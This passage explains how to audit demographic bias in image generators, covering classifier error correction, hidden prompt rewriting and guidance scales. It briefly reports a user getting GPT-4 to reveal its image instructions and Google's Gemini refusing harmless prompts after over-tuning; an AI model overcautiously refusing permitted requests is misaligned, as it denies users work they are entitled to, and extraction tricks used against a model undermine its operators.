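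DeepFace's accuracy also depended on the trait. With version 2.1, it labelled 68.7% of "happy" women as women, but only 11.3% of "unhappy" ones. If the prompts "a happy person" and "an unhappy person" each produced equal numbers of women and men, an auditor using DeepFace would count about 35% women for the first and 6% for the second, and might report that the generator associates unhappiness with men. These rates treat the prompt as the correct label, and the generator may have drawn some unhappy women who really do look like men. But FairFace labelled 91.3% of the same faces as women, so most of the errors are probably DeepFace's.

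Gupta and Brown used DeepFace and counted 76.4% men in their pictures. They argue that only a large classifier error, always in the same direction, could explain this figure away, and they call such an error implausible. Doh and colleagues found errors of that kind. With their error rates for version 2.1, the formula changes Gupta and Brown's count for that version from 22.7% women to 44%. However, those rates come from tightly cropped faces and probably don't apply to pictures of people at work. In Gupta and Brown's study, one of the two researchers checked 50 pictures by hand and disagreed with DeepFace on two. If DeepFace had labelled half the women as men throughout, there should have been about 11 disagreements.

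With two disagreements in 50, the error rate could still be as high as about 14%. If all those errors were women labelled as men, the true share of women would be about 37% instead of the measured 23.6%. The pictures would still show mostly men, but the gap from an even split would be half as large.

The direction of the error depends on the classifier, so an auditor can't assume that every classifier undercounts women. In an earlier test of companies' gender-detection services on generated faces, *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models* (2019) found that the services mislabelled men as women more often than women as men.

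A check from October 2026 is more reassuring about newer generators. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) prompted FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large for groups of people of the same race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". They kept only pictures with the right number of faces and ran three classifiers on the 1,832 faces that remained. One was CLIP, which can label a face by choosing the description that best matches it.

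| Classifier | Perceived race: correct | Perceived race: no usable answer | Perceived gender: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 2.5% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 7.5% | 92.7% |

If these results carry over to ordinary prompts, FairFace's gender errors are far too small to explain a share of 12% women. But this was an easy test, because a prompt that spells out race and gender is likely to produce a typical face, while a neutral prompt such as "a surgeon" leaves more room for ambiguous ones. The test also used only four racial categories (white, Black, Asian and Indian), because the researchers dropped Middle Eastern and Latino as too easily confused with the others. CLIP's score may be too high, since both generators use CLIP text encoders to interpret their prompts. Finally, these are overall accuracies, and the correction requires separate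 rates for women and men. If women made up half the faces and DeepFace made all its gender errors on them, its 92.7% accuracy would mean that it classified only about 85% of women correctly.

It is safest to measure the classifier's error rates on the audit's own pictures rather than borrow them from another study. The auditor can draw a random sample from the pictures the classifier labelled "woman" and another from those it labelled "man", then have several people label both without seeing the classifier's answers. Suppose the classifier labelled 12% of all the pictures "woman" and 88% "man", and people see women in 78% of the first sample and 1% of the second. The corrected share of women is then $0.12 \times 78\% + 0.88 \times 1\%$, or about 10%.

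### Attributes without a sharp boundary

Age is harder to label than gender. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of eight generators, the FairFace classifier was right about gender for 97% of test faces and about age for 73%. Its age errors fell in neighbouring age groups. Being young is a matter of degree, so a classifier that labels each face as young or not young needs a cut-off.

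Zhang and colleagues measured how much such cut-offs matter. They trained unconditional generators on CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and DeepFashion, which has more than 800,000 pictures of clothes. These generators take no prompt, so neither wording nor guidance could influence the result. For each dataset, they also trained a classifier on the original labels and ran it on 10,000 generated pictures and on real pictures that were not used to train the generator. They then compared the share of pictures with each attribute. Using the same classifier on both sets keeps many of its errors out of the comparison, provided it errs equally often on both.

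For clear-cut attributes, such as "male" or "eyeglasses", the average shift between real and generated pictures fell to 0.71 percentage points on CelebA and 0.98 on DeepFashion. For attributes on a spectrum, such as "young", "smiling" or "big nose", it never fell below 3.25 points on CelebA and 4.73 on DeepFashion. Sampling error was not the main reason for the shifts, because random sets of 10,000 real faces differed from the full set by much less.

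The explanation lies in how the classifier decides. It gives each picture a score and answers "yes" if the score is above a cut-off $c$. Let $g(x)$ be the density of pictures at score $x$, and suppose that every generated picture scores higher than its real counterpart by a small amount $\delta$. The share of "yes" answers then changes by

$$\left|\int_{c-\delta}^{c} g(x)\,dx\right| \approx \delta\, g(c).$$

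The change in the count depends on how many pictures score just below the cut-off. Scores for "male" form two clusters with few pictures between them, so a small shift in scores moves almost no pictures across the cut-off. Scores for "young" are crowded around the cut-off. If 10% of the pictures lie within each unit of score there, raising every score by 0.3 units increases the share of faces labelled "young" by three percentage points. If 1% lie within each unit, the same shift adds 0.3 points. A generator that slightly smooths everyone's skin could therefore appear to have replaced some older people with younger ones.

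Zhang and colleagues sorted the attributes by the density at the cut-off, so whether an attribute counts as "on a spectrum" depends partly on the classifier. When they switched classifiers, "blond hair", "bangs" and "5 o'clock shadow" changed category. But the sorting broadly matches human judgement. In an earlier study of CelebA, two people labelled 1,000 images and agreed at least 85% of the time on most of the clear-cut attributes, and less often on most of the others.

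Zhang and colleagues also trained BigGAN, a generator that works differently from a diffusion model, on the same faces. It matched their large diffusion model on an overall measure of image quality, variety and novelty, but its attribute shifts were considerably larger. A smaller diffusion model also had larger shifts than the large one. Since the data and the classifier stayed the same, the difference comes from the generator. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BigGAN may have stopped producing some kinds of picture, a known weakness of its type. But BigGAN and the small diffusion model also made washed-out, less detailed pictures, which could have changed the classifier's scores without any change in who was in the pictures.

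These results show only that a good diffusion model, without prompts or guidance, reproduced clear-cut attributes to within about a point on average. CelebA has no labels for race. Its faces are posed portraits with binary gender labels, so the small shift for "male" may not hold for blurred figures in the background of an office.

### Perceived race and the limits of two genders

People often disagree about someone's perceived race. Girrbach and colleagues had two annotators label 648 images and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.654 between the two annotators and averaged 0.638 between the annotators and the classifier. The annotators often disagreed about whether someone was white, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about whether someone was East Asian or Southeast Asian. In the October 2026 check, the three classifiers agreed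 far more closely, at 0.94 on a similar scale, but that check used typical faces and left out the categories that people confuse most.

The classifier thus agrees with a person almost as well as another person does, but because people disagree with each other, the correction formula has no undisputed labels to correct towards. An auditor can still correct towards the majority view of a panel, and should then report who was on it. A gap of 40 points between white and Black faces will probably remain if the panel changes, but a gap of five points between white and Latino faces may not. Merging the categories that people confuse makes the labels more reliable but hides any bias between the merged groups.

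Agreement on gender was much better. The annotators and the classifier never confused men with women, and disagreed only when the annotators chose "unclear" or "mixed". But high agreement on two labels doesn't show that two are enough. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) distinguish gender identity, which nobody can read from a face, from perceived gender, which affects how others treat a person. They consider every automatic prediction of gender illegitimate to some degree, because it overrides people's authority over their own gender. This applies even to labels on invented people, because they reinforce the same system of classification.

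Dong and Wang nevertheless argue that predicted labels can validly measure discrimination against women and femininity, because that discrimination often depends on how a person looks to others. They recommend such labels only where no reasonable alternative exists, and with a narrow definition of what the label means. An auditor can test a definition such as "looks like a woman to most viewers of this picture." Predicted labels can't validly measure discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people. DeepFace labels every figure as either a man or a woman, so a generator that never draws an androgynous person can receive the same score as one that often does.

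## Testing the prompt and any hidden rewriting of it

Once an auditor trusts the count, the cheapest thing to change is the prompt. A request for "a photo of a surgeon" leaves the person's gender, race and age open, so something in the system has to settle them. In an open model, the trained generator does. In a commercial service, prompt rewriting may settle them first, and the user may never see the new text. An auditor can separate the two in four steps:

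1. Run neutral prompts in several wordings.
2. Run the same prompts with rewriting switched off where the service allows it, or without the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer puts in front of every request.
3. Record any rewritten prompt that the service returns.
4. Run prompts that name the missing group, such as "a photo of a female surgeon", to see whether the model can draw it.

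### How rewriting can hide a skew

Suppose a company adds a service that rewrites prompts before they reach the invented surgeon generator. The rewriter adds "woman" to 40% of the requests for a surgeon, "man" to 20% and nothing to the rest.

| Word added | Share of requests | Women in those pictures | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "woman" | 40% | 98% | 39.2 points |
| "man" | 20% | 2% | 0.4 points |
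| none | 40% | 12% | 4.8 points |
| All requests | 100% | 44.4% | 44.4 points |

The service's output, as users see it, is 5.6 points from an even split. Without the rewriter, the model draws 12% women, 38 points from even. The rewriter therefore narrows the gap by 32.4 points, and a developer who licensed only the model would not get that correction.

The same mistake would spoil a comparison with the training data, where women are 30% of the surgeons. Testing through the service would make the model seem to draw a share of women 14.4 points higher than in the data, when its own share is 18 points lower. A repair that ignores the rewriter can also miss its target. If the developer retrains the model to draw 50% women from a neutral prompt, the share in the service's images rises to 59.6%.

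### Wording the neutral prompt

One wording doesn't represent the range of prompts people type. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) started with 3,217 neutral prompts about activities, places, objects and jobs. The researchers wrote each prompt in five ways, beginning with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague", and had five open models draw 40 pictures of each version. The choice of opening caused no significant skew towards men or women, but the rest of the prompt had a large effect. Averaged over the models, women appeared in about 3% of the usable pictures for prompts about mowing and 88% for those about baby care.

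Descriptive phrases can matter as much as the activity. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* reports that adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. The researchers found such phrases with a language model that builds a prompt word by word. At each step, their program keeps the continuations that read naturally and push the pictures towards a chosen group. It estimates this effect from the image generator's internal activity. The researchers discarded prompts that revealed the group.

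In Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts written by people produced 53% men, a language model's ordinary prompts 69%, and the prompts from the search 91%. In a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce bias, the figures were 49%, 59% and 76%. The last figure in each series is close to the worst case, because the search was designed to find prompts that produce bias. The first two sets of prompts were not, yet their results still differed by 10 to 16 points, so the result of any audit can depend on who writes the prompts.

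An auditor should therefore spread the pictures over many wordings and treat each wording as one observation. Suppose the pictures from ten wordings, 100 each, are on average 12% women, and the share varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 8 points. The 95% margin for the average is then about 6 points. Treating the thousand pictures as repeats of one prompt would give a margin of 2 points, which is too narrow if the claim is about surgeons in general.

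### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

In July 2022, OpenAI changed how DALL·E 2 responded to prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the new technique is applied "at the system level" but doesn't explain how it works. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. If that is a ratio of two percentages, the percentage before the change was at most about 8%, but the percentage after it could be anything from a few per cent to nearly 100%. The figure also measures users' impressions, so an auditor can't convert it into a share of women or of Black people.

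Around the same time, users noticed text in their pictures that they had not asked for, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. This suggests a crude test, which is to end a prompt with "holding a sign that says". If the service adds a word to the end of the prompt, that word may appear on the sign. A blank sign would not rule out hidden rewriting, because the service may insert its words elsewhere or leave that particular prompt unchanged.

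OpenAI was more open about the next version. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT, turned a vague request into a detailed prompt before it reached DALL·E 3. People in pictures from an early trial tended to be "primarily white, young, and female", so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to specify more diverse people. Most audits of occupations, by contrast, found too few women. Trial users chose their own requests, which may have differed from an auditor's list of jobs.

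OpenAI scored several ways of rewriting prompts by how well they followed its guidelines. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step to the tuned instructions raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the tuned instructions alone because the second step added delay and complexity. The scores measure how well the rewritten prompts matched OpenAI's preferences, so they don't show how much the people in the images changed. OpenAI also acknowledged that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning and introduce its own biases. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human features to things that weren't human.

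Such instructions can change without announcement. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) recounts that Derek Leben got GPT-4 to reveal its image instructions in December 2023. GPT-4 was to specify people's gender and ancestry, with "EQUAL probability" for different ancestries. Leben and Vincent Conitzer reported that the rule was gone the next month. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence because the chatbot can invent text. An audit should still record its dates, since two audits a month apart could have tested the same image model and reached different results.

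Google's Gemini is the best-known case of an adjustment that went too far. In February 2024, three weeks after launching image generation in the Gemini app, Google stopped it from generating images of people. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two reasons. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without accounting for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as some historical scenes. The system had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts.

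Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote only of Gemini's "tuning". This could mean adding words to prompts, as many people assume, but it could equally mean further training. He also wrote that the image feature was built on a separate model, Imagen 2. Sending the same historical prompts straight to Imagen 2, with any rewriting off, would have helped to separate these explanations. If Imagen 2 had drawn the scenes accurately on its own, the fault would have been in what Google built around it.

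### Switching rewriting off and recording it

According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a language model adds detail to prompts for Imagen 3 and 4 by default, but developers can turn this off by setting the enhancePrompt parameter to false. The service returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words, as most neutral prompts do. Google warns that pictures may be worse with the rewriter off, so an auditor should check that a change in the count isn't caused by pictures that are harder to classify.

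OpenAI provides two routes to its image models. On the first, a chat model calls an image tool and, according to OpenAI's *Image generation*, "will automatically revise your prompt". The revised text comes back with the picture, but the guide lists no option for turning revision off. On the second, a developer sends the prompt directly to the image model. OpenAI's *Images*, the reference for this route, lists a field for a revised prompt but says the current GPT image models don't return it. Those models may receive the prompt unchanged, or the prompt may be revised without the developer being shown the change.

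The newest of them, GPT-Image-2.6, also has a "complexity" setting, which controls how much the model plans before rendering, according to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide. Planning could determine a person's gender just as a rewriter could, and OpenAI's listed response fields don't include the plan. An auditor can at least run the prompts at low and high complexity and compare the shares.

Venice's *Prompt enhancement* explains that this smaller service returns the rewritten text only when it has applied a rewrite. If the text is missing, the generator used the original prompt, so the auditor can tell an unchanged prompt from a missing record.

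The auditor can sort the pictures as in the table above, by whether the rewritten prompt mentions a woman, a man or neither. But the pictures in the "neither" row may not show what the model does with the original prompt, because a rewriter can add details such as "with intense focus" without using any gendered words. It is better to send the image model three prompts with rewriting off: the original, the full rewrite, and the rewrite with its gendered words removed. Comparing the first and third shows the effect of the other added details, and comparing the second and third shows the effect of the gendered words. On OpenAI's services, the nearest equivalent is to collect revised prompts from the chat route and send all three versions by the direct route.

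Besides rewriting prompts, a service can filter the pictures its model makes. DALL·E 3's filters blocked some finished pictures. When one of them detected a sexually suggestive picture, the service ran the prompt again and steered the sampler away from such content. OpenAI noted that unwanted suggestive pictures were a particular problem for women, so such filters may lower the share of women even when the prompt and the model stay the same. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT and the developer interface sometimes had different safeguards, so a result from one may not hold for the other. Nobody can rerun these tests on DALL·E 2 or DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's developer interface, because the company retired both there on 12 May 2026.

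### Prompts that name the group

The invented generator draws women 98% of the time when the prompt contains "woman", so it can draw female surgeons, and the 12% is its default when the prompt leaves gender open. If the 98% were only 60%, the auditor should first look at some of the pictures, because the classifier may be labelling women in surgical masks as men. If the classifier is right, the model doesn't always follow the word "woman", and a rewriter that adds it can't fully correct the default.

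A score of 98% is weak evidence about what the training data contained. The data may have included many female surgeons, or it may have included few and the model combined what it learned about women with what it learned about surgeons. In a commercial service, even a failure is hard to interpret. Raghavan gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a request that Gemini should follow exactly, and apologised that it hadn't always done so. If such a request fails, the service may have refused it or rewritten the prompt, and the underlying model may still be able to draw the picture.

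Naming a group can also change attributes that the prompt left open. OpenAI tried a prompt in which a woman plays the violin beside a male guitarist. The violinist tended to look Asian when the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, but she did not tend to look African when it described him as African. An auditor who tests named groups should therefore count the unspecified attributes as well as the specified one.

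### When the image model contains a language model

Some newer generators use a language model as the text encoder. SANA uses Gemma 2 and Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, and both put a fixed instruction, or system prompt, in front of the user's words before encoding them. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) concludes that these system prompts are a primary driver of social bias. The paper's experiments are the fullest published test of this part of a generator, but they support a weaker conclusion.

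They used 1,024 prompts, 256 at each of four levels of detail:

- an occupation, such as "a botanist";
- an occupation with one attribute, such as "an Asian CEO";
- an occupation with an attribute and an activity, such as listening to music;
- a long description that another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, expanded from the occupation alone.

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, tested six models. A later revision tested eight, four with a language model of this kind and four with older encoders such as CLIP and T5. Each model drew ten pictures per prompt, and a vision-language model judged the main person's gender, age, ethnicity and body type, leaving out any attribute that the prompt had named. If $p$ is the list of observed shares for an attribute with $N$ groups and $u$ is the list of equal shares, the bias score for one prompt is

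$$B = \frac{\lVert p-u\rVert_2}{\sqrt{1-1/N}}.$$

The score runs from 0 for equal shares to 1 when every picture shows the same group. With two genders, it is twice the distance between either gender's share and 50%. Qwen-Image's average gender score of 0.925 means that, on average, about 96% of the pictures for a prompt showed the same gender. With only ten pictures per prompt, even a model that chose men and women by tossing a fair coin would average about 0.25 rather than 0.

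Park and colleagues found more bias in the systems with language models, but the margin was small. With InternVL3 as the judge, SANA scored 0.862 overall and Qwen-Image 0.867, compared with 0.806 to 0.842 for the four models with older encoders. With GPT-4o as the judge, one of those four, FLUX.1 Kontext, scored 0.886, higher than SANA's 0.859. When the researchers divided age into different groups, two of the four scored above SANA.

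Even a wide margin would not have shown that the language model was responsible, since the two families also differ in their training pictures and architecture. Removing the system prompt is a much better test, because everything else in the generator stays the same. It barely changed the pictures:

| Model | System prompt | Gender score | Average of four attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA | Default | 0.906 | 0.876 |
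| SANA | Removed | 0.916 | 0.867 |
| Qwen-Image | Default | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Qwen-Image | Removed | 0.917 | 0.890 |

SANA's gender score even rose slightly. On plain occupation prompts, with InternVL3 as the judge, the four models with older encoders averaged 0.793. Removing the system prompt lowered SANA from 0.845 to 0.832 and Qwen-Image from 0.848 to 0.844. This closed a quarter of the gap between SANA and that average, and less than a tenth of the gap for Qwen-Image. The language model's own associations may account for some of the rest, but removing the instruction can't test that because the language model stays in place. If the denoiser was trained on text encoded with the instruction, removing it also gives the denoiser slightly unfamiliar input.

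The evidence that the system prompt contributes to the bias comes mainly from text. Park and colleagues gave Gemma 2 SANA's system prompt with each user prompt, had it write ten descriptions, and noted whether most of them mentioned a man or a woman. For "a farmer", all ten mentioned a man, and all ten of SANA's pictures showed one. Across the occupation prompts, the descriptions and pictures leaned toward the same gender in 64% of cases. The figure was 55% when the prompt named an attribute and 53% when it also gave an activity.

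These percentages overstate the connection between the descriptions and the pictures. If each leaned male for 70% of occupations and they were otherwise unrelated, they would still agree 58% of the time. SANA also never uses such a description to make a picture. It passes Gemma 2's internal numbers to the denoiser, so the revised paper treats the written text as a diagnostic probe. The descriptions and the pictures may agree because both reflect the same stereotypes.

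In another test, the language model chose which sentence sounded more natural, for example "He is a plumber" or "She is a plumber". Without the system prompt, 27% of the occupations it had associated with men became neutral, as did 36% of those it had associated with women. The system prompt therefore affects the language model, but most of that effect seems not to reach the pictures.

Park and colleagues also concluded that expanding prompts amplifies bias, and some of their expansions add a gender. For example, a home health aide became "a professional woman in her late 40s". The scores are mixed. With expanded prompts, Qwen-Image's score rose from 0.859 to 0.940, while SANA's fell from 0.857 to 0.848, although SANA's rose when InternVL3 was used for scoring. The design also exaggerates the effect, because the researchers expanded each occupation once and used the same text for all ten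 pictures. If that text mentions a woman, nearly all ten pictures will show one. A service that writes a new expansion for each request could mention women half the time and men half the time, which would produce a balanced set of pictures.

The paper's remedy, FairPro, has the language model identify stereotypes a request might trigger and then write a new system prompt for that request. This lowered SANA's average score from 0.876 to 0.790 and Qwen-Image's from 0.902 to 0.844, several times the effect of removing the default instruction. A fixed instruction to be fair made both models slightly worse on the occupation prompts. Developers can therefore reduce a skew with a new system prompt even when the default one did little to cause it, so a new prompt's success is not evidence that the default caused the skew.

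## Keeping the trained model and changing how it generates

An auditor who has a copy of the model can keep the prompt fixed and change how the model generates. This is the cleanest test of the algorithm because the training pictures and the trained weights stay the same. If the share of women among generated surgeons rises from 12% to 20% when the auditor changes the sampler, the sampler accounts for those 8 points. The test can't isolate the effects of the training objective or the network's design, because both have already shaped the weights used in every run.

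Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out a design for such a test. The auditor draws one batch of starting noise and reuses it at every setting, so that a lucky batch can't favour one setting over another. The result is the largest gap from the target at any of the $K$ settings, with a margin that holds for all of them at once:

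$$\epsilon_N = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\alpha)}{2N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of pictures per setting and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. With five settings, the 95% margin is 16 points for 100 pictures per setting and 5 points for 1,000. If the range given by the estimate plus or minus the margin includes the auditor's tolerance, the audit is inconclusive.

The attribute classifier's error rates may also change with the setting, so the auditor has to check some pictures by hand at each one.

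### Picking the likeliest picture

In the PULSE dispute, nobody had shown whether the search could turn a majority in the data into nearly all of the output. Jalal and colleagues gave a simple reason why a search might. Suppose 80% of the animals in a dataset are dogs and 20% are cats, and the pictures are so blurred that even the most cat-like blur is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the animal is a dog is then at least

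$$\frac{0.8 \times 1}{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

A program designed to be right as often as possible will draw a dog every time. Posterior sampling instead picks a picture at random, in proportion to its probability given the blur. It would produce a cat from the most cat-like blur one time in three, and over many pictures the share of cats would be 20%, as in the data.

PULSE doesn't calculate these probabilities, so the argument applies to it only loosely, but it behaved in much the same way. Jalal and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on unequal mixtures of cats and dogs, then gave PULSE and posterior sampling 125 blurred pictures of the minority animal and 500 of the majority. With blurred pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, the results were:

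| Training data | Method | Minority drawn as majority | Majority drawn as minority | Minority share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% dogs | PULSE | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 | 5.4% |
| 80% dogs | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 | 18.2% |
| 80% cats | PULSE | 123 of 125 | 1 of 500 | 0.5% |
| 80% cats | Posterior sampling | 94 of 125 | 71 of 500 | 16.3% |

Changing only the method brings the minority's share most of the way back to 20%, while the training data determines which animal nearly disappears. The team's comparison on human faces, which includes the Obama picture, is a weaker test because PULSE used StyleGAN2 there and posterior sampling used a different generator.

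Posterior sampling also treats the two animals unequally. When the generator was trained mostly on dogs, posterior sampling redrew 56% of the cats as dogs but only 12% of the dogs as cats. Jalal and colleagues prove that if one group is a majority and the blur can hide which images belong to it, no method can both preserve the groups' shares and give every group the same error rate.

### Truncation in earlier generators

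*Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect in ordinary generation, where there is no blurred picture to match. The study tested StyleGAN2-ADA, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. Truncation moves the list of numbers behind each face towards the average list, which makes the faces cleaner but more alike. It has no effect at level 1 and makes every face the same at level 0.

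Crowd workers labelled 69% of a sample of FFHQ faces as white and 4% as Black. Without truncation, the generator reproduced this balance to within sampling error. At a truncation level of 0.5, Black faces fell from 4% of the output to 0%. When the researchers trained the generator on a set that was 80% Black and 20% white, truncation increased the share of Black faces instead, so it favours whichever group is in the majority. Developers still have a reason to use truncation, because raters preferred the faces at level 0.5 to untruncated ones in 58.7% of comparisons.

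Maluleke and colleagues suggested testing whether guidance has the same effect in diffusion models. It often does, but it doesn't always favour the majority.

### What guidance does to group shares

Guidance multiplies the difference between the denoiser's predictions with and without the prompt by the scale $w$. Apart from a negative factor, the predicted noise is a gradient: it gives the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a picture $x$ without a prompt and $p(x \mid y)$ its probability with prompt $y$. The guided direction is then

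$$\nabla \log p(x) + w\,\big[\nabla \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla \log p(x)\big].$$

Bayes' rule gives $p(x \mid y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)/p(y)$. Since $p(y)$ is the same for every picture, the bracket equals $\nabla \log p(y \mid x)$, and the whole expression is the gradient belonging to the distribution

$$p_w(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^w .$$

The term $p(y \mid x)$ measures how well a picture fits the prompt. At $w=0$ the prompt has no effect. At $w=1$ the formula gives $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution the model is trained to learn, so guidance is effectively off. Above 1, a good fit counts for more than it does at $w=1$. An auditor comparing papers should check how each one numbers the scale. *How I Met Your Bias* calls ordinary prompted sampling $w=0$, so its $w=2$ is $w=3$ here.

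Now suppose that $p(y \mid x)$ has one value for every picture of a woman and another for every picture of a man, and let $r$ be the first divided by the second. If $S_w$ is the share of women at scale $w$, then

$$\frac{S_w}{1-S_w} = \frac{S_0}{1-S_0}\; r^{\,w}.$$

Suppose women make up 50% of unprompted pictures and 20% at $w=1$. The odds of a picture showing a woman have fallen from 1 to 1/4, so $r = 1/4$. With the same data and model weights, raising $w$ to 2 lowers the odds to 1/16 and women's share to 5.9%, and raising it to 3 lowers them to 1/64 and 1.5%.

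Pictures within a group don't all fit a prompt equally well, and that variation can create a skew by itself. For example, say the unprompted pictures show equal numbers of men and women. Every man has a fit of 0.5 with "surgeon", while half the women have 0.9 and half have 0.1. Both groups average 0.5, so women are 50% of the surgeons at $w=1$. At $w=2$ the shares depend on the average of the squared fits, which is 0.41 for women and 0.25 for men, so the share of women rises to 62%. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that the formula keeps group shares constant at every scale if the fits have the same distribution within each group, which is a stricter condition than equal averages.

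A real sampler doesn't follow the formula exactly, because the formula describes the guided direction separately at each noise level, and the resulting distributions don't form a single process that ends at $p_w$. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reviews several proofs that the final distribution differs from $p_w$. *What does guidance do?* (2024) analyses a simple case in which strong guidance pushes the output to the edge of what the prompt allows, away from the prompt's most typical examples.

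Pfrommer and colleagues also tried prompts that produced two versions of a picture about equally often at guidance scale 1, such as a subject facing left or right. As they raised the scale on a FLUX model, one version became more common, but the other still appeared at high scales. Although these versions were not demographic groups, the result is a reason to treat the 1.5% as an illustration, not a forecast.

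### How much guidance matters in current generators

Kim and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 with the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by each of 33 occupations. They generated three batches of 100 pictures at each of five guidance scales per model and used CLIP to label gender. On FLUX.2, the share of women varied by 15.9 percentage points between scales 1 and 5, averaged over the occupations.

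They divide a group's skew at scale $w$ into two parts:

$$Q^{w} - T = \big(Q^{w} - Q^{\text{ref}}\big) + \big(Q^{\text{ref}} - T\big),$$

where $Q^w$ is the group's share at that scale, $Q^{\text{ref}}$ its share at a reference scale and $T$ the target. They call the first part guidance bias and the second model bias. The arithmetic resembles the earlier split between training data and output, but here the first part is a measured causal effect, because the two runs differ only in the scale.

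Guidance has a large effect on the skew in FLUX.2, but most of the skew remains without it. On average, the share of women was 44.3 points from an even split at each occupation's worst scale and moved by 15.9 points across the scales. With guidance off, at scale 1, it must therefore still have been at least 28.4 points from even on average. Changing the guidance scale can't show which of the other possible causes produced the remaining skew.

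The split also depends on the reference scale. In the idealised example, the share of women at $w=3$ is 48.5 points below an even split, and three choices of reference divide those points very differently:

| Reference scale | Women at that scale | Model bias | Guidance bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 points | 48.5 points |
| 1 | 20% | 30 points | 18.5 points |
| 2 | 5.9% | 44.1 points | 4.4 points |

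For ordinary models, Kim and colleagues use a guidance scale of 1. They support this with an experiment in which digits stand for occupations and the colours red and green stand for gender. In the training data, the share of red ranged from 20% to 80% across digits. At scale 1, the generated shares differed from the training shares by 2 percentage points, and the gap widened as guidance increased. About two thirds of this change occurred between the two lowest scales. The tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 started at a scale of 2.5, so they probably missed much of the effect in that model.

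Models that other researchers had already debiased are run at a guidance scale of 7.5, the scale used to debias them. One such version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 still varied by 19.3 points between scales 2.5 and 12.5. Debiasing a separate copy for each scale reduced that range only to 17.9 points. A developer who reports that a model is balanced should therefore report the guidance scale too.

### Why male majorities grow more

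In the formula, a group's share stays constant only if it equals the group's share of unprompted pictures. A larger share grows with guidance and a smaller one shrinks, so 50% is the dividing line only when the unprompted pictures are evenly split. If they are 63% women, the results become lopsided:

| Women at $w=1$ | Women at $w=2$, unprompted share 50% | Women at $w=2$, unprompted share 63% |
|---|---|---|
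| 20% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| 55% | 59.9% | 46.7% |
| 80% | 94.1% | 90.4% |

With the 63% share, an 80% male majority grows by 16.5 points, an 80% female majority grows by 10.4 points, and a slight female majority becomes a male majority.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern in 100 combinations of occupation and wording. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the share of the gender that holds most of the real jobs in 96.2% of combinations for male-majority occupations, but only 39.6% for female-majority ones. On Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75.0% and 70.8%. The dividing line was about 63% women on FLUX.2 and 61% on Stable Diffusion 3, so they infer that both models' unprompted distributions lean female. Different neutral wordings for the same occupation could fall on opposite sides of the line, so guidance can also magnify differences between prompts.

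The inference is indirect, and the dividing line is only a rough guide. In the experiment with coloured digits, where half the training data were red, the line fell at 45%. But Kim and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the presumed cause, the numbers that encode the empty prompt. They shifted these towards "male" and left the model unchanged. The dividing line moved to 50% on FLUX.2 and 52% on Stable Diffusion 3. The difference in amplification between the two sides of the line fell from 3.8 points to 0.3 on Stable Diffusion 3. On FLUX.2 it fell from 8.2 points to 4.7, so more than half of it needs another explanation.

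A female lean is surprising in models that presumably learned from web pictures, which tend to show more men. Both models' training data are private, so outsiders can't trace the source of the lean. Kim and colleagues suggest that the developers may have rebalanced the data or the training objective. If so, the correction may have backfired, because when the unprompted pictures show more women, guidance pushes pictures of occupations harder towards men.

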